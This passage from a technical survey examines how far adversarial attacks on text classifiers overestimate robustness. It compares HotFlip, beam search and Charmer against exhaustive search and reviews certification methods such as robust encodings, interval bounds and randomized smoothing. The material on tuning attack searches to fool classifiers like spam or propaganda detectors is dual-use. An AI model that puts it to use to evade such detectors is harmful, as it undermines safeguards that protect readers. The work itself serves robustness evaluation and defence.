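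In 2025, Fazla and colleagues tested much wider beams against a RoBERTa classifier that detects propaganda. The attack succeeded on 93% of texts with a beam width of 10 and on 100% with a width of 20, while the average number of queries rose from 531 to 1,334. The test covered only 30 texts, so the difference in success is two texts. The number of candidates per word also rose from 10 to 20, so either change could have caused the improvement.

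Increasing the width to as much as 100 could not raise the success rate further. It took up to 16,500 queries per text, but the altered texts were somewhat closer to the originals. Fazla and colleagues also varied the number of candidates from 30 to 70 with the width fixed at 40, but the success rate was 100% at every setting. On the full test set, a width of 60 with 80 candidates reached 97%, so the perfect scores on 30 texts were partly luck.

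### Dividing a fixed number of queries

A wider beam, more candidates and repeated runs all use more queries, so an evaluator with a limited number of queries can widen the beam only by testing fewer candidates or doing fewer runs.

The table compares four ways to use about 4,000 queries on a text of 20 five-letter words, which the search visits in a fixed order. The unchanged word counts as an option. The last two columns show how likely the candidates are to include the typos needed for an error. In the first of these columns, one word has nine harmful typos and the others have none. In the second, an error requires one particular typo in each of two words.

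| Beam width | Candidates per word | Runs | Queries | One word, nine harmful typos | Two words, one particular typo in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all 181 | 1 | 3,640 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 40 | 1 | 3,936 | 90% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 4 | 8 | 3,840 | 81% | 0.4% |
| 45 | 4 | 1 | 3,980 | 19% | 0.05% |

These are the chances of having the right candidates, which the attack needs but which don't guarantee success. A beam of 1 has access to every typo, but it will drop the first typo of the pair unless that typo is the most harmful option for its word. A beam of 45 would probably keep the first typo, but it almost never has both typos to try. When candidates are chosen at random, it makes sense to enlarge a very small set before widening the beam much. A good ranking reduces the need for a larger set, since 40 well-chosen typos may include most of the harmful ones.

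The best search method also depends on the query limit. Yoo and colleagues found that, on Yelp and the short film reviews, greedy search over ranked words had the highest success rate at low limits, but ordinary greedy search and beam search overtook it at higher ones. Ranking words by deletion uses one query per word before the attack changes anything, so at the very smallest limits even a random order did better.

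In *LBA* (2026), the ranking of two attacks reversed as the query limit rose. At the lowest limit, TextBugger, an attack that uses typos and near-synonyms, succeeded on 42.5% of texts and TextFooler on 26.2%. At the next limit they were almost level, at 75.2% and 74.7%. At the highest, TextFooler reached 96.1% and TextBugger 78.4%.

Once any attack has broken a text, further queries on it cannot lower the bound. An evaluator can therefore run a quick greedy search first and keep the wide beam and large candidate set for the texts it fails to break. Zhao and colleagues did something similar with long texts, running ordinary beam search first and their more demanding version only where it failed. The evaluator can use some of the remaining queries to test random candidates, which guards against systematic errors in the ranking.

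None of these studies measured how best to divide a fixed number of queries among beam width, candidates and repeated runs. Yoo and colleagues varied the width without varying the number of candidates, Li and colleagues varied the number of candidates for greedy attacks only, and Fazla and colleagues changed both at once or started from a success rate that could not rise. *PivotAttack* (2026) compares complete attacks at six limits between 50 and 500 queries, but these attacks also differ in many other ways. For typos, no published measurement shows whether a search with four random candidates per word would gain more from a fifth candidate, a wider beam or a second run.

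## How far above the true value has the bound been found to lie?

In published comparisons, attack accuracy is 0 to 49 percentage points above robust accuracy. All of these comparisons come from cases where exhaustive search is feasible, either because the attacker may make only a few changes or because the classifier treats many altered texts as the same input.

### Up to three changes per text

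Huang and colleagues trained small convolutional networks in four ways and tested each with HotFlip and exhaustive search. Ordinary training used only the original texts, and random augmentation added randomly altered copies. Adversarial training added altered texts that HotFlip picked as especially harmful. Verifiable training reduced a calculated worst case over all perturbations, without using a search.

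| Allowed changes | Training | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under HotFlip | Robust accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 3 typos | ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% | 26.2 |
| | random augmentation | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% | 24.1 |
| | adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% | 49.1 |
| | verifiable | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 0.0 |
| SST, 3 synonyms | ordinary | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% | 1.5 |
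| | random augmentation | 85.4% | 72.7% | 71.6% | 1.1 |
| | adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% | 2.2 |
| | verifiable | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% | 0.7 |
| AG News, 2 typos | ordinary | 89.5% | 75.4% | 65.1% | 10.3 |
| | random augmentation | 88.4% | 77.5% | 72.0% | 5.5 |
| | adversarial | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% | 3.9 |
| | verifiable | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% | 0.0 |

On SST, adversarial training appeared to raise accuracy under three typos from 36.5% to 74.9% when tested with HotFlip, but robust accuracy rose only from 10.3% to 25.8%. About two-thirds of the reviews that withstood HotFlip could still be misclassified with three or fewer typos. With synonyms, the bound was never more than 2.2 points above robust accuracy.

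HotFlip also missed errors that a single change could cause. Replacing "provides" with "gives" in a review of a romp "that hollywood too rarely provides" turned a positive prediction negative, and replacing "loudly" with "aloud" in "fails loudly" turned a negative one positive. The pruning of combinations can't easily explain these misses, so HotFlip's gradient estimates probably ranked the harmful word too low.

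### Mixtures of edits

Zhang and colleagues made the same comparison on similar networks, but let the attacker combine different kinds of edit. They tested their training method, A3T, which searches for harmful versions of some kinds of edit and calculates a worst case for the others. A3T(HotFlip) uses HotFlip for the search, while A3T(search) tests the perturbations one by one. HotFlip augmentation is a form of adversarial training.

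Each cell shows accuracy under HotFlip followed by robust accuracy, in percent. The attacker could make up to two edits of each kind, except in the last three rows, where it could make only one of each. "Wrong keys" are neighbouring-key typos.

| Allowed edits | Ordinary | Random augmentation | HotFlip augmentation | A3T(HotFlip) | A3T(search) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News: swaps, wrong keys | 71.5 / 60.1 | 75.7 / 68.2 | 85.7 / 84.9 | 86.4 / 86.4 | 86.8 / 86.8 |
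| AG News: deletions, wrong keys | 79.0 / 62.5 | 81.3 / 69.4 | 84.9 / 82.7 | 87.1 / 85.7 | 87.4 / 86.2 |
| AG News: insertions, wrong keys | 79.1 / 59.0 | 81.2 / 69.7 | 85.9 / 82.6 | 87.4 / 85.5 | 87.8 / 86.5 |
| SST-2: stop words deleted, synonyms | 68.9 / 64.4 | 70.0 / 66.0 | 74.4 / 68.3 | 73.5 / 70.2 | 74.4 / 71.2 |
| SST-2: words duplicated, synonyms | 55.8 / 47.9 | 54.2 / 49.7 | 68.7 / 56.0 | 69.7 / 57.7 | 70.7 / 62.7 |
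| SST-2: all three word edits | 54.8 / 42.4 | 56.1 / 46.2 | 69.0 / 51.0 | 68.1 / 55.1 | 69.8 / 59.8 |
| SST-2: swap, wrong key | 36.5 / 23.0 | 47.1 / 28.2 | 63.9 / 34.8 | 54.8 / 35.2 | 57.1 / 48.7 |
| SST-2: deletion, wrong key | 50.7 / 25.8 | 56.4 / 29.3 | 67.1 / 38.0 | 58.2 / 32.9 | 62.5 / 44.8 |
| SST-2: insertion, wrong key | 51.0 / 24.4 | 57.0 / 33.8 | 70.4 / 33.4 | 66.3 / 44.7 | 65.0 / 55.2 |

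The widest gap is 37.0 points, for HotFlip augmentation on SST-2 with one insertion and one wrong key. On AG News, the gaps reach 20.1 points for ordinary training but stay below 3.5 for HotFlip augmentation and both versions of A3T.

### When the bound ranks classifiers wrongly

With one swap and one wrong key on SST-2, HotFlip augmentation has 63.9% accuracy under attack, compared with 57.1% for A3T(search). Under exhaustive search, A3T(search) is ahead, with 48.7% to HotFlip augmentation's 34.8%. The ranking of these two classifiers also reverses in the other two character mixes on SST-2. With an insertion and a wrong key, HotFlip augmentation ranks first of five under attack but fourth by robust accuracy, slightly behind random augmentation.

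Huang and colleagues' results show a similar reversal. Under three typos, adversarial training leads verifiable training by 74.9% to 73.1%, but its robust accuracy is 47 points lower.

HotFlip ranks the wrong classifier higher in 11 of the 108 comparisons that the two tables allow between classifiers tested on the same edits. None of the 11 is on AG News, and in 10 of them the overrated classifier had been trained on texts chosen by HotFlip. Some of these reversals involve differences of less than a point, which might disappear with another training run, but the largest differences are far too big to disappear that way.

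Attack accuracy can also exaggerate how much more dangerous one type of edit is than another. On SST-2, the ordinary classifier scores 36.5% under HotFlip when the attacker may swap letters and 50.7% when the attacker may delete them instead, so swaps look much worse. Its robust accuracy differs little between the two, at 23.0% for swaps and 25.8% for deletions.

Readers can also mistake accuracy under attack for robust accuracy. Jones and colleagues cite 74.9% as the robust accuracy of Huang and colleagues' certified training, but Huang and colleagues' table lists it as the HotFlip accuracy of the adversarially trained network. The error did not affect the conclusion, because Jones and colleagues' best defence had a robust accuracy of 80.7% on SST-2, higher than both 74.9% and the correct figure for certified training.

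### Separating the search from the classifier

A gap can be small because the search is good or because there is little for it to find. Call an example breakable if the classifier labels it correctly as written but gets at least one perturbation wrong. The attack's miss rate is the share of breakable examples on which it finds no error. If the attack surface includes the original text, and originally misclassified texts count as errors after the attack, then

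$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{attack}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{rob}} = (\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{std}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{rob}}) \times \text{miss rate}$$

The share of breakable examples is the clean accuracy minus the true robust accuracy. For Huang and colleagues' ordinary classifier under three typos, it is 79.8 − 10.3 = 69.5 percentage points. HotFlip missed 26.2 of those points, a miss rate of 38%. For the adversarially trained classifier, 53.2 points were breakable and HotFlip missed 49.1 of them, or 92%.

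### Training against the attack used for testing

The next table gives the miss rates calculated from both studies. The first three rows come from Huang and colleagues and the rest from Zhang and colleagues. The last column covers adversarial training and HotFlip augmentation.

| Allowed edits | Ordinary | Random augmentation | Trained on HotFlip's texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST: 3 typos | 38% | 36% | 92% |
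| SST: 3 synonyms | 10% | 8% | 21% |
| AG News: 2 typos | 42% | 34% | 44% |
| AG News: swaps, wrong keys | 42% | 39% | 47% |
| AG News: deletions, wrong keys | 66% | 66% | 71% |
| AG News: insertions, wrong keys | 71% | 64% | 79% |
| SST-2: stop words deleted, synonyms | 25% | 29% | 49% |
| SST-2: words duplicated, synonyms | 23% | 14% | 51% |
| SST-2: all three word edits | 31% | 28% | 60% |
| SST-2: swap, wrong key | 25% | 40% | 80% |
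| SST-2: deletion, wrong key | 49% | 58% | 75% |
| SST-2: insertion, wrong key | 51% | 57% | 87% |

Training on HotFlip's texts raised HotFlip's miss rate in all twelve cases, though only slightly on AG News. Random augmentation raised the miss rate in four cases, lowered it in seven and left it unchanged in one. Random augmentation also improved robust accuracy in all twelve, so HotFlip's miss rate does not always rise when a classifier becomes more robust.

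The likely explanation is that the classifier learns to resist the texts HotFlip tends to pick, while other texts still fool it. It may also learn gradients that steer HotFlip away from the classifier's weak points. Neither study tested these mechanisms. A direct test would be to attack the same classifiers with a second search not used in training and check whether its miss rate also rose.

The bound can be close to the true value even after training against the attack. On AG News with swaps and wrong keys, HotFlip augmentation raised robust accuracy from 60.1% to 84.9%, within two points of the model's standard accuracy. The attack missed 47% of the breakable examples, but there were so few of these that the bound was only 0.8 points too high.

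### Larger attack surfaces

Huang and colleagues point out that, on SST, gaps were wider for typos than for synonyms and the typo attack surface was much larger. But the two tests also differed in the networks and the kinds of edits they used.

Zhang and colleagues' ordinary word-level classifier provides a cleaner test, since the same network was attacked under nested sets of allowed edits. When the attacker could already duplicate words and substitute synonyms, also allowing it to delete stop words lowered the classifier's robust accuracy by 5.5 points, from 47.9% to 42.4%. Accuracy under HotFlip fell by only 1.0 point because HotFlip missed most of the successful attacks that deletion made possible. The gap between HotFlip accuracy and robust accuracy therefore widened from 7.9 to 12.4 points.

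Allowing more synonym replacements can also widen the gap between the bound and the true robust accuracy. In Huang and colleagues' tests, accuracy under the HotFlip attack levelled off as the number of allowed replacements grew, but exhaustive search kept finding new errors.

The number of possible versions of a text still predicts the gap badly on its own. An SST-2 review with 205 changeable characters has about 42,000 versions with up to one deletion and one wrong key, if each character has one neighbouring key. The first 30 characters of an AG News story have up to 190,000 versions with two of each. Yet for HotFlip augmentation, the gap under these edits was 29.1 points on SST-2 and 2.2 on AG News, mainly because 38.6% of the reviews were breakable, compared with 3.1% of the news stories.

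The kind of edit also seems to matter. With ordinary training, HotFlip missed 25% of breakable SST-2 reviews when the attacker could swap letters, but about half when the attacker could insert or delete one. On AG News, the rate rose from 42% for swaps to 66% for insertions and 71% for deletions. One conjecture is that gradients predict the effect of insertions and deletions poorly because these edits shift all the characters after them. The AG News comparison is also inexact, because the attacker could change 35 characters with swaps but only 30 with the other edits.

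### Rare harmful texts

A classifier might misclassify only a handful of a text's thousands of versions, which leaves any search few errors to find. Robust training could make such texts more common by first removing the errors that affect many versions.

The results for A3T(search) on SST-2 fit this idea. That classifier did not train on HotFlip's texts, yet HotFlip missed 37% to 64% of its breakable examples across the six mixes, a larger share than for ordinary training in every mix. But HotFlip missed an even larger share for the classifier trained with HotFlip augmentation, also in all six mixes, even though that classifier had more breakable examples than A3T(search). Rarity therefore probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

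The evidence is indirect because a breakable example may have one harmful version or thousands, and the accuracies don't show which. An exhaustive search that continued past the first error could count the harmful versions of each text, and these counts could be compared between the texts HotFlip broke and the texts it missed.

### The small gap on encoded models

Jones and colleagues also ran their beam search on two versions of their defence, which replaces similar words with a shared code before the text reaches BERT. The connected-components version groups words more coarsely than the agglomerative-clusters version. The figures are averages over the six GLUE tasks.

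| Encoding | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under beam search | Robust accuracy | Gap in points | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected components | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% | 0.6 | 22% |
| Agglomerative clusters | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% | 2.1 | 44% |

For agglomerative clusters, the search missed almost half of the breakable examples. The gap is still small because only 4.8% of the examples were breakable.

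Encoding also leaves an attack fewer distinct inputs to search. On average, every allowed version of a text produced the same codes for 45.9% of the test examples with agglomerative clusters and 61.9% with connected components. The bound is exact on these examples for any attack, even one that returns the original text. Most examples from SST-2 and RTE had fewer than nine distinct encodings, so trying a few typos per word could cover a large part of the inputs BERT might receive. Without the encoding, BERT receives a different input for nearly every typo.

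The gap was smallest, at zero, for letter reordering. The connected-component encoding built for that attack gives all allowed letter orders of a word the same code, so standard, attack and robust accuracy were all 81.4%. The zero gap therefore does not measure how well the search works.

Therefore, neither the gap nor the miss rate carries over to undefended models. The same search lowered the accuracy of BERT with a typo corrector from 78.2% to 35.3%. If that bound were also 2.1 points too high, robust accuracy would be about 33%. If the search had instead missed 44% of the breakable examples, robust accuracy would be about 2%. The results for the encoded models don't favor either assumption.

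Even a small gap between the bound and the true value can reverse a close ranking. On the question-pair task QQP, agglomerative clusters had higher accuracy under attack than connected components (83.2% to 82.7%) but lower robust accuracy (81.4% to 82.2%).

Jones and colleagues also limited how many words the attacker could change, and found that changing four was enough to lower accuracy to the unrestricted robust accuracy on every task. So the errors their beam search missed didn't require typos in many words. The search may have missed them because its small candidate sets left out the necessary typos, though Jones and colleagues did not test a larger set against the exact values.

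### Almost exact results for a single edit

Abad Rocamora and colleagues found the smallest gaps on classifiers without encodings in 2025, when they compared Charmer with exhaustive search, allowing one character edit. They trained three kinds of small convolutional network on each of four datasets, for twelve comparisons in total.

| Dataset | Accuracy under Charmer | Robust accuracy | Largest gap in points | Speed-up over exhaustive search |
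|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 39.68% to 48.81% | 39.68% to 48.78% | 0.04 | 1.2 to 2 times |
| AG News | 47.90% to 62.20% | 47.87% to 62.07% | 0.13 | 3 to 4 times |
| IMDB | 61.17%, 67.43%, 46.87% | 61.00%, 67.43%, 46.73% | 0.17 | 9 to 16 times |
| Fake news | 86.67% to 92.00% | 86.67% to 92.00% | 0.00 | 15 to 17 times |

On IMDB, up to 14% of the reviews were breakable, and Charmer missed at most 2% of those. Its accuracy on SST-2 is less impressive because it took almost as long as exhaustive search for some networks.

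Several conditions favoured Charmer. It had to find only one edit, not a combination of edits, and the classifiers had not been trained against it. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also designed it to test candidates by querying the classifier instead of relying on a gradient. The networks may also have been easier to search because their training limited how far one edit could move the output. The study does not separate the effects of these conditions.

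It also can't show how far the bound lies above the true value with two edits, where exhaustive search ran out of time. For one kind of network on AG News, accuracy under Charmer's two-edit attack was 46.47% and certified accuracy was 13.93%, so the robust accuracy could lie anywhere between them, a range of more than 32 points.

### Current language models

No published study appears to compare attack accuracy with robust accuracy for a large language model used as a classifier. For BERT, exact values exist for encoded inputs and for the single-word replacements that Xu and colleagues tested, but not for typos in every word.

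Two attack studies from 2026 do not compute exact values. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) compares three word-changing attacks on the same classifiers. One classifier's accuracy fell from 76.83% to 44.28% under the weakest attack, 27.58% under the next and 5.82% under a genetic algorithm. Running only the weakest attack would have given a figure 38 points higher than the genetic algorithm did. However, the genetic algorithm changed almost twice as many words as the other two attacks, so the three figures may not measure robustness to the same set of allowed changes.

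*DecisionRobust* (2026) tests Jev, a model that makes decisions about text and images. Of the eight text-editing attacks, Charmer had the highest success rate on each of the four groups of texts tested with all eight. Many of the changed predictions failed a check that the original label still applied, so the raw success rate overstated how often the attacks exposed real errors.

In the same benchmark, Jev's decision sometimes differed across eight identical requests, a problem the small networks did not have. Testing each perturbation once therefore can't establish that the model is robust, because a text labelled correctly on the first run may be labelled incorrectly on the second. Calculating the exact robust accuracy would require a fixed output for each text or a rule for combining repeated runs.

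Exhaustive search is computationally feasible for the smallest attack surfaces. If the attack allows one neighbouring-key typo, testing every version of 1,000 SST reviews would take at most 206,000 queries to a deterministic model.

### Pooled attacks on images

Studies of image classifiers have found some bounds to be very loose and others fairly tight. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019), every competing attack gave a robust accuracy at least 50.4 percentage points higher than the study's own attack did in at least one case. The study's own attack also gives only an upper bound, so the true overestimate may have been larger.

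*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) came much closer to the true value by combining attacks. For each image, it took the smallest change that altered the prediction from a pool of six attacks and random noise, then computed the exact minimum with a solver. The pool's smallest change was on average 4.09% larger than the exact minimum on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 2.21% larger on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, with about 2,250 images tested from each. A faster version of the pool did about as well.

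These are errors in distance, so they can't be read as gaps in accuracy. If the allowed change is 0.100 and the smallest harmful change is 0.098, a pool that finds only a change of 0.102 wrongly counts the image as robust. An image whose smallest harmful change is 0.050 would be counted as non-robust even if the pool overestimated it by a similar amount. The effect on accuracy depends on how many images have their smallest harmful change just inside the limit.

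The networks were also small, with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. The comparison left out 12% of the MNIST cases and 16% of the CIFAR10 cases because the solver did not find the exact minimum. Images may be easier to search than text, since an attack can adjust a pixel by a tiny amount and follow the gradient but cannot change a letter slightly. None of the text comparisons above pooled several attacks before measuring the gap.

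## Can the exact value or a lower bound be computed instead?

Researchers can compute the exact robust accuracy or a lower bound, but only for classifiers that meet certain conditions. Robust encodings leave so few distinct inputs that researchers can check them all and compute the exact value. Interval bound propagation calculates limits on the output of a specially trained network, and randomised smoothing replaces the classifier's answer with a vote over its answers on many randomly altered copies of the text. Both methods give certified accuracy, which is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

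### Robust encodings

Jones and colleagues put a fixed function $\alpha$ in front of the classifier. It replaces every word with a code, and the classifier $g$ receives only the codes:

$$f_\alpha(x) = g(\alpha(x)), \qquad \alpha(x) = (\pi(x_1), \dots, \pi(x_L))$$

If a word and all its typos have the same code, misspelling the word does not change what $g$ receives.

Jones and colleagues created the codes by sorting 100,000 common English words into clusters. Each cluster's code is its most frequent word, so BERT still reads ordinary words. A misspelling gets the code of the most frequent word it could have come from. For example, "aet" could be a typo of "at" or "abet", so it gets the code of "at". A string that is not a typo of any listed word becomes a blank.

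An encoding is stable if each word's typos map to few codes, and it has high fidelity if different words get different codes. These goals conflict. Giving every word its own code would maximize fidelity, but many typos could then change the input. Using the same code for all words would make the encoding perfectly stable but useless.

The connected-components encoding prioritizes stability, so it puts any two words that share a typo in the same cluster. This creates long chains of words. "At" and "about" have no typo in common, but "at" shares the typo "aet" with "abet", and "about" shares "abot" with "abet", so all three get the same code.

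The agglomerative-clusters encoding balances the two goals by looking for clusters with a high value of

$$\gamma\,\mathrm{Fid} + (1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{Stab}$$

$$\mathrm{Stab} = -\sum_w \rho(w)\,|B_\pi(w)|, \qquad \mathrm{Fid} = -\sum_w \rho(w)\,\lVert v_w - \mu_{c(w)} \rVert^2$$

Here $\rho(w)$ is the frequency of word $w$, and $|B_\pi(w)|$ is the number of codes its typos can be mapped to. The vector $v_w$ has a 1 in the slot for $w$ and 0 elsewhere, and $\mu_{c(w)}$ is the frequency-weighted average of these vectors over the word's cluster. For a cluster of two words with frequencies $a$ and $b$, the loss of fidelity is $2ab/(a+b)$. Merging two common words therefore loses a lot of fidelity, while adding a rare word to a common one loses little.

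Suppose that "at" makes up 5 of every 1,000 words, "about" 2 and "abet" 0.01. Jones and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.3. Putting "abet" in a cluster with "at" lowers the fidelity term by $0.3 \times 0.02 = 0.006$ and raises the stability term by $0.7 \times 0.01 = 0.007$, because the typos of "abet" now lead to one code fewer. Adding "about" to the cluster would raise the stability term by another 0.007 but lower the fidelity term by about 0.86. The algorithm starts with each word in its own cluster and keeps making the best merge until no merge helps, so it would leave "about" out.

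The number of encoded versions of a text is the product of the number of codes each word can take. If three words in a 20-word review have two possible codes and the rest have one, the allowed typos produce at most $2^3 = 8$ different inputs, and testing all eight shows whether the example is robust. With 14 such words, there would be up to 16,384 inputs. Jones and colleagues counted any example with more than 10,000 as an error, but this affected only 0.009% of the test examples.

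Few words in a text have more than one possible code, which probably explains why changing four words was enough to reach the worst case on every task.

Agglomerative clusters lowered BERT's average accuracy on clean text from 86.2% to 76.1%, with losses from about 4 points on MRPC to more than 15 on MNLI. Connected components lowered the average by 13.5 points and left BERT at 52.7% on RTE, barely above chance. Raising $\gamma$ on SST-2 improved standard accuracy but widened the gap between standard and robust accuracy, so robust accuracy first rose and then fell.

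An encoding works with any classifier that can train on encoded text, and Jones and colleagues used the same clusters for all six tasks. However, the exact value applies only to the encoding and classifier together, not to a BERT model that reads the original words. A perfect typo corrector would preserve more information than the codes do, but existing correctors make mistakes, and finding the harmful mistakes requires searching the whole attack surface again.

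### Interval bound propagation

A neural network turns each word or character into a list of numbers called an embedding, so a whole text corresponds to a point in a space with many dimensions. Huang and colleagues enclosed all the perturbations of a text in one region of this space and calculated how much the network's output could change across that region.

For a single change, their region is the smallest convex shape that contains the original text $x_0$ and all its one-change versions. For up to $\delta$ changes, they move every corner $\delta$ times as far from the original. If $p_1, \dots, p_\delta$ are one-change versions that differ from $x_0$ in different positions, the text with all $\delta$ changes is

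$$x_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{\delta} (p_i - x_0) = \frac{1}{\delta} \sum_{i=1}^{\delta} \big[x_0 + \delta\,(p_i - x_0)\big]$$

The right-hand side is an average of the stretched corners, so it lies inside the region. For three typos, the longest SST review has 1,436,026 perturbations but needs only 206 corners.

The first layer of the network processes every corner, and each neuron's lowest and highest values form its interval. The remaining layers need only two passes, one for the lower limits and one for the upper limits.

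Take a neuron that computes $\max(0,\; 2a - b + 1)$, where $a$ lies between 0 and 1 and $b$ between 0 and 3. Because $b$ has a negative weight, the sum is lowest when $a$ is smallest and $b$ is largest:

$$2 \times 0 - 3 + 1 = -2$$

It is highest when $a$ is largest and $b$ is smallest:

$$2 \times 1 - 0 + 1 = 3$$

The sum therefore lies between −2 and 3, and the neuron's output lies between 0 and 3. The next layer takes this interval as its input. After the last layer, every label has a lowest and a highest possible score. If the lowest score of the correct label is above the highest score of every other label, no perturbation can change the prediction.

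The intervals can be much wider than the range of values the network produces. Suppose two neurons depend on the same $a$, again between 0 and 1. The first computes $2a + 1$, which lies between 1 and 3, and the second computes $2a$, which lies between 0 and 2. If the correct label's lead is the first minus the second, it is always 1. But interval arithmetic subtracts the highest value of the second from the lowest value of the first, which gives $1 - 2 = -1$, so the certificate fails even though the prediction can never change. Every further layer can add impossible combinations like this one, so the bounds tend to loosen with depth.

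For this reason, Huang and colleagues trained their networks to have tight intervals. Their training loss was

$$L = \kappa\,\ell(z, y) + (1-\kappa)\,\ell(\hat{z}, y)$$

where $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, $z$ holds the scores for the original text, and $\hat{z}$ combines the lowest possible score of the correct label with the highest possible scores of all the others. They started with $\kappa = 1$, which is ordinary training, and gradually lowered it to 0.25. On the resulting networks, the certificates covered about as many examples as exhaustive search did.

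On networks without this training, the bounds were too loose to certify most examples. One cause may be that synonyms often have very different embeddings, which makes the region large. When Huang and colleagues switched to embeddings that place synonyms close together, the number of certified examples rose by up to 33.2%.

They tested the method only on shallow convolutional networks. Jones and colleagues explain that it does not carry over to BERT because typos change the number of tokens BERT receives, and because BERT's activation functions sometimes fall as their input rises, which makes the bounds hard to calculate. BERT is also much deeper than those networks.

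The method assumes a fixed text length, so insertions and deletions are a problem even for small networks. Abad Rocamora and colleagues handled these edits by running most of the network on every one-edit version of a text and building the intervals afterwards. This took slightly longer than exhaustive search, which would have given the exact answer.

### Limiting the effect of each edit

Abad Rocamora and colleagues then developed a faster certificate for character edits. It calculates $G$, the most that one insertion, deletion or replacement can change the correct label's lead over another label. If the lead is 2.7 and $G$ is 1, two edits can reduce the lead to 0.7 at worst, so they cannot change the prediction. The method requires one run of the network and took at most 0.01 seconds per AG News story, while exhaustive search over single edits took at least 15 seconds.

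$G$ is the product of a limit for each layer, and it can grow very large in ordinary training. One network trained this way on SST-2 had a standard accuracy of 86.1% and a $G$ of about 450, and the method certified none of its predictions against even one edit. Scaling down every layer so that $G$ could not exceed 1 raised certified accuracy to 10.7% but lowered standard accuracy to 65.6%.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tried penalising a large $G$ during training. In one case the strongest penalty produced a certified accuracy of 55.7%, but that network gave nearly every review the same label. Such a classifier is useless, even though typos rarely change its output.

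The method does not yet cover transformers, the type of network behind BERT and current language models. There is no fixed limit on how much a transformer's output can change per unit of change in its input, and splitting text into tokens is another difficulty.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs only the classifier's predictions, so it works with large models. It makes many randomly altered copies of a text, classifies each one, and returns the label with the most votes. Two similar texts produce largely the same altered copies, so their votes cannot differ much.

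*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) applies this to synonym attacks by randomly replacing words in each copy with allowed synonyms. Its certificate covers only replacements, so it no longer holds if an attacker inserts even one word. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) covers insertions, deletions and substitutions of words by randomly deleting words from each copy.

Let $p$ be the probability of deleting each word, and suppose that an attacker replaces $r$ words. With probability $p^r$, the random deletions remove all $r$ of them, and what remains is the same as if the attacker had done nothing. The share of votes for any label can therefore change by at most $1 - p^r$. In the worst case the top label loses that much and the runner-up gains it, so the top label, with share $\mu_1$, stays ahead of the runner-up, with share $\mu_2$, if

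$$\mu_1 - \mu_2 > 2\,(1 - p^r)$$

Solving for $r$ gives the certified radius, the number of edits that cannot change the result:

$$r = \left\lfloor \log_p \left(1 - \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{2}\right) \right\rfloor$$

Huang, Marchant and colleagues proved that substitutions are the worst case, so the same radius also covers insertions and deletions.

| Words deleted | Radius if the label leads by 95% to 5% | Radius if the vote is unanimous |
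|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 3 |
| 90% | 5 | 6 |
| 95% | 11 | 13 |

Deleting more words allows a larger radius but leaves the classifier with less text. AG News stories average 38 words, so deleting 95% of them leaves only about two. Accuracy on these stories was 93.3% with 80% of the words deleted and 87.8% with 95% deleted.

The next table gives the main results for RoBERTa. LUN and SatNews test detection of unreliable and satirical news, and SpamAssassin tests spam detection.

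| Dataset | Average length | Words deleted | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with smoothing | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 words | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 words |
| IMDB | 231 words | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 words |
| SpamAssassin | 228 words | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 words |
| LUN | 270 words | 90% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 words |
| SatNews | 385 words | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 words |

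On SpamAssassin and LUN, the median radius is the largest possible at a 90% deletion rate. The IMDB reviews are about as long as the spam messages but have a much smaller radius, perhaps because a single word such as "not" can decide the sentiment of a review.

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises this ceiling for long texts by making the deletion rate depend on length. Its basic rule deletes at least a fixed share of the words and leaves at most about $k$ words on average. If the minimum rate is 90% and $k$ is 22, a 100-word message loses 90% of its words, while a 1,000-word message loses 97.8%. By the formula above, a unanimous vote on the longer message would be safe against 31 substitutions, compared with six at a 90% rate.

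Insertions and deletions complicate the proof because they change the length of the text and therefore the deletion rate. The *AdaptDel* certificate handles this by checking every mix of insertions, deletions and substitutions for a given number of edits. Across four datasets, the variable rate increased the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average. It also increased the median number of texts that a certificate covers by a factor of up to $10^{30}$.

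The radius was still small on harder tasks. On Yelp reviews with five possible ratings, smoothing with a fixed rate lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 69.3% to 58.6% and gave a mean radius of 0.75 words, counting misclassified reviews as zero. The variable rate raised the mean radius to 0.99 words but lowered accuracy further, to 57.0%.

### What a smoothing certificate guarantees

The guarantee is statistical because computing exact vote shares would require running the classifier on every possible selection of words, which means about 275 billion runs for a 38-word story. Both smoothing studies used 1,000 random copies to choose the label and another 4,000 to estimate the vote shares at 95% confidence, so each certificate has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. A cautious reader could subtract five percentage points from a test set's certified accuracy, but the real error is probably much smaller,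 because a slightly wrong estimate matters only if it pushes the radius past a whole number.

The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, meaning the vote as a whole. A developer who certifies the vote but then uses RoBERTa alone, to avoid a thousand runs per text, has no guarantee.

### Bracketing the true value

When a certificate and an attack cover the same classifier, texts and attack surface, the robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack. Abad Rocamora and colleagues (2025) report both for character edits. For each dataset, the table shows the network with the highest certified accuracy for two edits. For one edit, the lower end of the range comes from the better of two certificates, interval bounds or the limit per edit. The upper end of each range is the accuracy under the Charmer attack.

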